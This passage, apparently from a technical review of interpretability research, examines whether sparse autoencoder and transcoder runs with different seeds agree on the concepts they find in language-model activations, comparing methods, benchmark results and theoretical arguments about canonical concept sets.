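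The effect on benchmark scores was mixed. Sparse probing accuracy stayed between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four versions, and the language model's loss when using the reconstruction was 4.00 with AbsTopK and 3.97 with TopK. But the score for spurious correlation removal fell from 0.381 with TopK to 0.330 with AbsTopK and 0.293 with the multistep encoder. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test may favour TopK, because the test sets latents to zero, and in a TopK dictionary zero clearly means a concept is absent. Latents that can be negative are also harder to describe, because someone has to work out what a negative activation means as well as a positive one.

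### Searching for the code during training

Choi and colleagues drop the encoder altogether. For every input, their method searches for the nonnegative code **a** that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{x} - D\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{a}\|_1.$$

It then keeps the latents that this search selects and recalculates their activations without the L1 penalty, because the penalty makes the activations too small. It updates the dictionary only after this step. Another term discourages pairs of very similar latents from being active together.

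They compared the method with six kinds of autoencoder on CLIP (an image model), DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia 160M, at three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. Averaged over these 36 settings, the method's dictionaries had a similarity of 0.84 between runs, and the activations of matched latents had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six alternatives, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best alternative for each measure, so the method mainly makes the activations more consistent.

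An experiment that removed parts of the method shows how misleading the similarity score can be. Each dictionary had 12,288 latents:

| Version | CLIP: similarity between runs | CLIP: duplicate latents | Pythia: similarity between runs | Pythia: duplicate latents | Pythia: dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| Search and recalculated activations | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 | 0 |
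| Full method | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

On CLIP, the search alone, without the similarity term, scored higher than the full method even though three quarters of the latents in its dictionary were near-copies of others. If two runs both contain many copies of the same few directions, the copies in one run match those in the other and raise the average. When Choi and colleagues removed duplicates before scoring, the search alone lost agreement while the full method kept its score.

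The new method's dictionaries largely agreed across seeds, but their latents still depended on dictionary size. A CLIP latent for golden retrievers in the smallest dictionary corresponded to six latents in the largest, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. The largest dictionary also allowed four times as many active latents, so both settings could have contributed. ReLU and TopK dictionaries kept almost the same retriever latent at both sizes. Across all four models, the new method's latents were more likely than ReLU and TopK latents to have several counterparts in the larger dictionary.

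Searching for a code takes many steps per input, whereas an encoder takes one. Choi and colleagues also leave open whether the gains extend to models with billions of parameters. Sparse probing worked about as well as with the other autoencoders, though slightly worse in some cases, such as five-latent probing on Pythia, where it scored 0.78 and the best score was 0.80.

The method also doesn't transfer directly to transcoders. The search requires the vector being reconstructed, which for a transcoder is the MLP's output. A transcoder is meant to describe how the MLP computes that output from its input, and a search on the output would skip that computation. The multistep encoder uses only the input, so it would avoid this problem, but these experiments didn't test whether it would make transcoders agree.

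### Pooling several runs

Another approach is to combine different runs rather than make them agree. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) considers two ways to do this. Bagging combines the latents of autoencoders trained from different starting weights. Since these autoencoders share some latents, the combined dictionary contains redundant ones. Boosting trains the autoencoders in sequence, each on the part of the activation that the earlier ones failed to reconstruct, which encourages them to learn different latents.

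Boosting and bagging can both capture more than a single run, but there is no obvious reason for two separate ensembles to agree. A boosted ensemble depends on its first run, which determines what is left for the others. A bagged ensemble keeps every latent that only one run found. If some latents never recur no matter how many runs are trained, as Paulo and Belrose's extrapolation suggests, the combined list would keep growing.

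Gerasimov and colleagues use several runs to select latents instead of accumulating them. They collect the decoder directions from many GPT-2 runs, keep one from each group of near-duplicates, and count how often each recurs. They use the 16,384 most common directions as the starting dictionary of a new autoencoder, which they train for about 2 million more tokens. Four source runs are enough to fill most of the dictionary with latents that recur often.

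As expected, a dictionary chosen for recurring latents contains few unstable ones, but it also had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary run and similar benchmark scores. A dictionary built from the least frequent latents did worse than one trained from random weights on the same number of tokens. So the frequent latents are enough for reconstruction, at least on average, though a dictionary selected this way could still leave out rare concepts.

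Changing the loss was less successful. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little, since unstable latents contribute little to ordinary reconstruction. This reduced the fraction of unstable latents but substantially worsened explained variance. They note that pooling avoids this trade-off only because it draws on several runs, and that they have not shown a single run can do the same. Pooling also multiplies the compute needed for training.

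### Agreeing on the wrong concepts

Training every autoencoder from the same seed, on the same text in the same order, would make the runs agree almost perfectly, but that agreement would not be evidence that the latents are right. Comparing runs can reveal only errors that differ between them.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments with ordered autoencoders on Pythia 70M, two runs that started from the same weights but trained on different text had an average similarity of 0.8 over the whole dictionary, and their latents were in almost the same order. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents moved little from where they started. A score of 0.8 would be respectable between runs with different seeds, but here it may mostly reflect the shared starting weights. Song and colleagues mention mutual feature regularisation as a proposed remedy, which forces the runs into alignment during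 training. Because the method itself produces the agreement, that agreement is also weak evidence that the runs found a canonical set of concepts.

The training objective can also make every run learn the same wrong latents. For the coloured shapes, a TopK autoencoder with nine latents and *k* = 1 can reconstruct everything exactly only by learning the nine combinations. Two successful runs would therefore agree perfectly, even though no latent in either has a similarity above 0.71 with a true colour or shape direction. Similarly, if an L1 penalty favours absorption, such as a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short", it does so in every run.

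Restricting the dictionary to the convex hull of the data would not correct this, because each of the nine combinations is a data point and so lies within the hull. If the data aren't centred, "blue" alone lies outside the hull, because every average of coloured shapes includes some shape. Fel and colleagues centre their data, which puts the pure colour differences inside the hull but leaves the combinations there too.

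Artificial data can reveal shared mistakes because they allow a comparison with the truth. Wang and colleagues built inputs from 100 known directions in 80 dimensions and trained ten runs of each kind of autoencoder:

| Autoencoder | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true directions |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Matryoshka, fixed portions | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| Matryoshka, random portions | 0.531 | 0.480 |
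| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 |

The TopK and Matryoshka runs resembled one another more than they resembled the truth, so they probably share some errors. For the ordered runs, Wang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.814 to the truth and 0.66 to one another. That is about what we would expect if the ordered runs' errors were unrelated, since 0.814 × 0.814 is about 0.66. Anyone who looked only at agreement between runs would have seen a modest improvement over TopK and missed most of the gain in recovery.

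Agreement predicts recovery better across a wider range of artificial settings. Choi and colleagues varied the method, the number of concepts and how unevenly they occurred, and found a correlation between agreement and recovery of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. But the concepts in their data occur independently, as do, essentially, those in Nelson and colleagues' artificial data. Absorption and hedging arise when concepts occur together, so these tests exclude the best-understood causes of errors shared across runs. SynthSAEBench, which includes hierarchies and correlated concepts, would be a harder test of whether methods that improve agreement also improve recovery.

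### Why consistency still matters

Disagreement between runs is still a problem. Song and colleagues call consistency a necessary standard but warn that it is "not a substitute for faithfulness". Nelson and colleagues argue that if a model has one true mechanism and two runs find different candidates for it, at least one of the candidates is wrong.

If two latents are supposed to represent the same true direction but are far from each other, they cannot both be close to it. For example, if their cosine similarity is only 0.3, the angle between them is about 73°, so at least one must be 36° or more from the true direction, which means its similarity to that direction is at most 0.81. If the two latents are perpendicular, at least one has a similarity to the true direction of at most 0.71. Researchers can apply this bound to a language model because it doesn't require knowing the true direction.

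Surplus latents can lower the average agreement between whole dictionaries even when runs recover the true directions well, as in Song and colleagues' artificial data. A low average is still evidence against the claim that the full list of latents is unique, but it doesn't show that any particular latent is wrong.

Claims that don't involve uniqueness can hold even when runs disagree. Song and colleagues accept that an inconsistent dictionary can be useful for exploration. For example, a researcher can test whether a latent detects legal citations, whether or not another run would have found it. But to claim that the latent is the model's own unit for legal citations, the researcher needs it to recur under new seeds, and preferably with different training text and a different dictionary size.

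## Does disagreement between runs show that there are no canonical concepts?

Disagreement between runs doesn't show that there are no canonical concepts. It shows only that sparse autoencoders, as people currently train them, don't reliably find a canonical set. The argument for this weaker claim has two premises:

1. If a method reliably recovers a unique set of concepts, independent runs of it agree.
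2. Independent runs of sparse autoencoders do not agree.

Disagreement between runs shows that sparse autoencoders do not reliably recover a unique set of concepts. It does not show that no such set exists, because the method can miss a set that does exist. In experiments on artificial data, researchers choose the true directions themselves, so a correct list exists, but runs can still disagree, as Wang and colleagues' TopK runs did.

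The argument also doesn't show that every latent is arbitrary. A few mismatched latents are enough to make two lists different. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment, about half of the latents appeared in nearly every run, so the random seed can't explain them.

Transcoder runs disagree too, so the same argument applies to them. The evidence below comes from sparse autoencoders unless stated otherwise.

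### Would successful runs agree?

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "method" means. If it means the whole training procedure, the premise is true almost by definition, because a procedure that reliably ends at one set will produce that set every time. If it means only the training objective, the premise can be false, because an objective could have a single best dictionary even though each training run stops at a different, worse one.

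If local optima cause the disagreement, as Paulo and Belrose believe, better training might remove some of it. Nelson and colleagues also suspect that optimisation is a cause, but add that their dictionaries may be too small to represent the activations adequately.

"Recovers" is also ambiguous. On Song and colleagues' artificial data, runs with surplus latents found nearly all of the true directions but still differed in their surplus latents. The premise therefore holds only if recovering a set means finding that set and nothing else.

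A real dictionary might have too many latents for common concepts and too few for rare ones. Song and colleagues simulated this imbalance with a dictionary of 80 latents and 800 true directions, split into ten equal groups, some of which were much more common than others. The number of latents a group received was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power of 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 latents and the rarest gets fewer than two. If latents were allocated in proportion to frequency, the most common group would get 27.

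A larger dictionary could have more latents than it needs for the common groups but still too few for the rare ones. Two runs might then disagree about common concepts because several latents fit equally well, and about rare concepts because neither run had enough latents to represent them all. A single agreement score combines both kinds of disagreement, although only the second means that the runs are missing concepts.

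### Finding part of a canonical set

Peng and colleagues argue that a canonical set could exist even though dictionaries vary with size and training data. They assume that the model builds its representations from a fixed set of *M* "atoms", more than the dictionary has latents. Their "recovery principle" is a theorem about which atoms a dictionary of *m* latents must contain if its error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. With the atoms in order of frequency, the dictionary recovers atom *i* whenever

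$$p_i \ge C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M),$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that atom *i* is present in an input and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. An atom must therefore be common compared with all the atoms beyond the *m*-th put together. The theorem covers every sufficiently good dictionary, so two runs with different seeds would share these common atoms but could differ in the rest.

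The guarantee may cover very few atoms. If the frequency of the *i*-th atom is proportional to *i* to the power −α, with α above 1, it covers a number of atoms proportional to

$$m^{1-1/\alpha}.$$

With α = 2, this is the square root of *m*, or about 360 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, before multiplying by an unknown constant. As α approaches 1, which is roughly its value for word frequencies, the exponent of *m* approaches zero and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. But concept frequencies may not follow the same pattern as word frequencies. Peng and colleagues also recovered many more atoms in simulations than the theorem guarantees.

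They tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, which represent a whole text as a single vector. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. 26% to 59% of latents matched between dictionaries trained on different collections of text. The median match rate was 1% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance.

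These results are evidence for a stable core of latents and count against Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that dictionaries diverge as they grow. But the core is small compared with a large dictionary, since 70% of 4,096 latents is only about 2% of 131,072. It may also be less stable than it appears, because Peng and colleagues compared the small dictionary with each larger one separately, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46°. A latent could therefore match one latent in the 8,192 dictionary and another in the 131,072 dictionary even if those two were at right angles. Results on embedding models may also differ from results on the token-by-token activations that most seed studies used.

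The theory also predicts, more surprisingly, that a broad latent that splits as the dictionary grows will come back once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the broad concept and the narrow ones. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for the prefix "a", which the best latent detected less well at intermediate sizes and better again at the largest. However, they had also raised *k* from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries the higher *k*, the dip disappeared. This suggests that too low a *k* causes some splitting, but the experiments are weaker evidence that a larger dictionary alone brings the broad latent back.

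### Which dictionary contains the atoms?

Leask and colleagues described the latents of a large dictionary as combinations of latents from a small one. Peng and colleagues work in the opposite direction, describing the latents of small dictionaries as "molecules" made of latents from the largest. One latent in their 4,096-latent dictionary responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Their 131,072-latent dictionary has separate latents for these meanings.

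Both decompositions can be accurate. A small dictionary may merge unrelated meanings of "transform" because it has too few latents, while a large one may combine "German" and "scientist" into a single "Einstein" latent because that makes the code sparser. But neither decomposition shows which latents are atomic, because each starts by choosing one dictionary to supply the parts. Peng and colleagues call the latents of their largest dictionary "proxy atoms" and present the molecular account as an illustration, which seems the right level of confidence.

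### How much does the matching rule matter?

The second premise, that runs disagree, could be wrong if decoder directions are the wrong thing to compare. Most studies compare them, but two latents can fire on exactly the same texts and still have different decoder directions.

This can happen when one concept never occurs without another. Suppose "golden retriever", with direction **r** and activation *r*, occurs only alongside "dog", with direction **g** and activation *g*. For any λ of at least 0,

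$$g\,\mathbf{g} + r\,\mathbf{r} = (g + \lambda r)\,\mathbf{g} + r\,(\mathbf{r} - \lambda\mathbf{g}).$$

On both sides, one latent fires on all dogs and the other only on golden retrievers, but the direction of the retriever latent changes. If **g** and **r** are perpendicular unit vectors, the retriever directions for λ = 0 and λ = 2 have a cosine similarity of only 0.45, so they would count as different latents under the usual test.

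Peng and colleagues use this identity to argue that, in a hierarchy, the theory determines when latents fire but not their exact directions. They rule out negative values of λ, which would allow feature absorption, by assuming that the narrow concept's activation can exceed the broad one's. Subtracting any fixed multiple of the narrow activation from the broad one could then give a negative result, which a latent's activation cannot be. If the broad concept were always at least as active as the narrow one, absorption would remain possible and could change when the broad latent fires.

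Comparing activations instead of directions has not removed the disagreement so far. When Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents matched by activation, compared with 73% and 69% by direction. In Nelson and colleagues' seed experiments, fairly similar dictionaries still activated substantially different sets of latents.

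Leask and colleagues found that cosine similarity predicts how similarly two latents fire, but they report this only for similarities above 0.5. Their finding therefore provides little evidence about pairs like the two retriever latents, which have dissimilar directions but fire on the same inputs.

Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching also give similar results on real dictionaries. A threshold other than 0.7 would change the percentages, but it is still fair to say that the runs partly agree.

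Runs might agree on subspaces even if they disagree on the directions within them. Song and colleagues mention subspace agreement as an alternative definition of consistency. If a model's units were planes or larger subspaces, there could be a canonical list of subspaces without canonical directions. However, the region that unstable GPT-2 latents share across runs has hundreds of dimensions, so it is much too coarse to count as one concept.

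### Can two different descriptions both be right?

Nelson and colleagues say that two different candidates for a model's true mechanism "surely cannot both be correct". But two different sets of latents could describe the same structure, much as two maps can use different grids for the same city. Whether the two sets conflict depends on what is claimed about each.

If a model represents hue as a continuous circle, two runs can reconstruct it exactly with differently rotated sets of latents. Removing a latent from one dictionary changes the activation, and the other dictionary can express the same change with its own latents. Both dictionaries describe the circle correctly. They conflict only if someone claims that one run's directions are the model's own units.

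The two transcoders for French legal text agree on ordinary text but disagree on unusual inputs. At most one of them can match the layer where they disagree, so Nelson and colleagues' claim holds.

Two descriptions can both be right if they predict the same results for every intervention, but if their predictions differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement on ordinary text isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Most seed studies haven't compared predictions about interventions, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement between runs is conflict and how much is only a difference in description.

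### Is there a list to find?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a universal list of what the model uses. They suggest thinking of concepts as useful ways to divide the activation space into categories that can be divided further. The seed experiments support their view of what sparse autoencoders produce, but are weaker evidence about what a better method could find, especially if the runs differ because training reaches different local optima.

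Leask and colleagues are undecided about whether canonical units exist. They recommend looking for other ways to identify them, and also choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. This caution fits their evidence, which covers two language models and no very large dictionaries. Peng and colleagues' results make a canonical set more plausible but do not establish that one exists.

Lewis Smith raises the most fundamental doubts in *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024). Smith accepts that networks store many concepts as directions, but doubts that they store nearly everything that way or that every such direction has a meaning people can grasp on its own. For example, a network might form plurals correctly through thousands of small adjustments to particular words, with no direction that stands for "plural". A list of directions would then leave out this ability, even if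 every run produced the same list.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have stated its case more confidently. He thinks the hypothesis is open to a regress: if a model understands a concept by activating a latent for it, we still need to explain how the model understands the latent. This is a good objection to treating labels as explanations, but it has less force against the claim that directions are the format in which a model computes. Those directions could form a canonical set even if people couldn't interpret them. Smith also finds this claim more defensible, though he remains sceptical of it.

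In a comment on the essay, Smith said he knew of no sign, even in toy models, that well-tuned autoencoders converge on a true set of concepts. "Sparse but Wrong" provides a counterexample in which an autoencoder with the right size and L0 recovered all 50 concepts from artificial data. But that experiment started with a list of directions, so it doesn't show whether real networks have one, which Smith doubted.

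Song and colleagues are more optimistic about sparse autoencoders and want researchers to report consistency routinely. They accept that universality for every latent is difficult, but argue that a useful decomposition has more scientific value if its parts are stable. They make an exception for one-off applications, where it can be more sensible to use the compute for longer training or a wider search over settings. Researchers who skip the consistency measurement should then state this as a limitation. This seems reasonable, because how much consistency matters depends on what someone wants to claim.

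### What four uses require

| Use | Does it need a complete list? | Does it need unique latents? |
|---|---|---|
| Listing every concept to support a safety claim | Yes | Not strictly |
| Naming the parts of a circuit | Only for the behaviour in question | Yes, if the parts are supposed to be the model's own |
| Steering or probing for a known concept | No | No |
| Finding unexpected hypotheses | No | No |

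If the goal is to list every concept, the list must be complete, because a missing concept could be the dangerous one. The list doesn't have to be unique, since two complete lists could divide the same content differently and either would do. But disagreement between runs is a warning sign, because a readable latent with no counterpart in another run may stand for a concept that the other run's list lacks.

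Keeping only the latents that recur wouldn't solve this, and could make the list less complete. Song and colleagues warn that consistency measures may favour frequent patterns over rare but important ones, such as those for low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours. Any reconstruction error may also contain concepts that no latent captures. And if Smith is right that networks can do things no direction represents, even a complete list of directions would leave those things out. A dictionary can still provide evidence that a model represents something worrying, but current dictionaries can't rule this out.

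A circuit that explains how a model answers one kind of question must include whatever matters for that answer, but it doesn't need to list everything else the model represents. If the explanation also claims that particular latents are the steps the model takes, those latents can't be just one of several equally good choices. Song and colleagues argue that circuits become suspect when the set of latents they are built from changes between runs.

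The claim "latent 17 activates latent 40" refers to one dictionary, but a coarser claim, such as "information about the country reaches the answer through these layers", could be true under several. For transcoders, this point rests on argument rather than measurement.

Steering a model means changing its behaviour by adjusting its activations, for example by increasing one latent. If careful tests show that increasing a latent makes answers more polite, it is useful for that purpose whether or not another run would have found it. The tests have to cover side effects and exceptions, because a good description of the latent can hide both. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability "paramount" for steering and oversight, which seems too strong for a single latent that someone has tested.

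Several runs are needed to support a general claim such as "sparse autoencoders find a latent for politeness", whereas "this latent makes the model more polite" can be tested on that latent alone. Song and colleagues' concern that steering results could be artefacts of the seed applies to the general claim. Anyone who retrains the dictionary also needs to find the latent again and repeat the tests.

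When a concept is known in advance, researchers can collect labelled examples and train a classifier for it directly, so a sparse autoencoder may not be the best tool. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that sparse autoencoders have done worse than simpler baselines at acting on known concepts.

The same paper argues that sparse autoencoders are most valuable when researchers don't yet know what to look for. Its examples include finding concepts that bias a model's outputs and concepts that predict health outcomes. Suppose a latent leads researchers to suspect that patients whose notes mention trouble sleeping return to hospital more often. They can test this by labeling new notes for sleep problems, without using the latent. The hypothesis can be true even if the latent never appears in another run.

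The test does need new data, because if researchers check 16,384 latents against an outcome unrelated to all of them, about 820 will be significant at the 5% level by chance. A second training run may suggest hypotheses that the first missed, but it also adds thousands more chances for a false positive. Because no run is complete, the absence of a latent for sleep problems would not show that they have no effect on the model's output.
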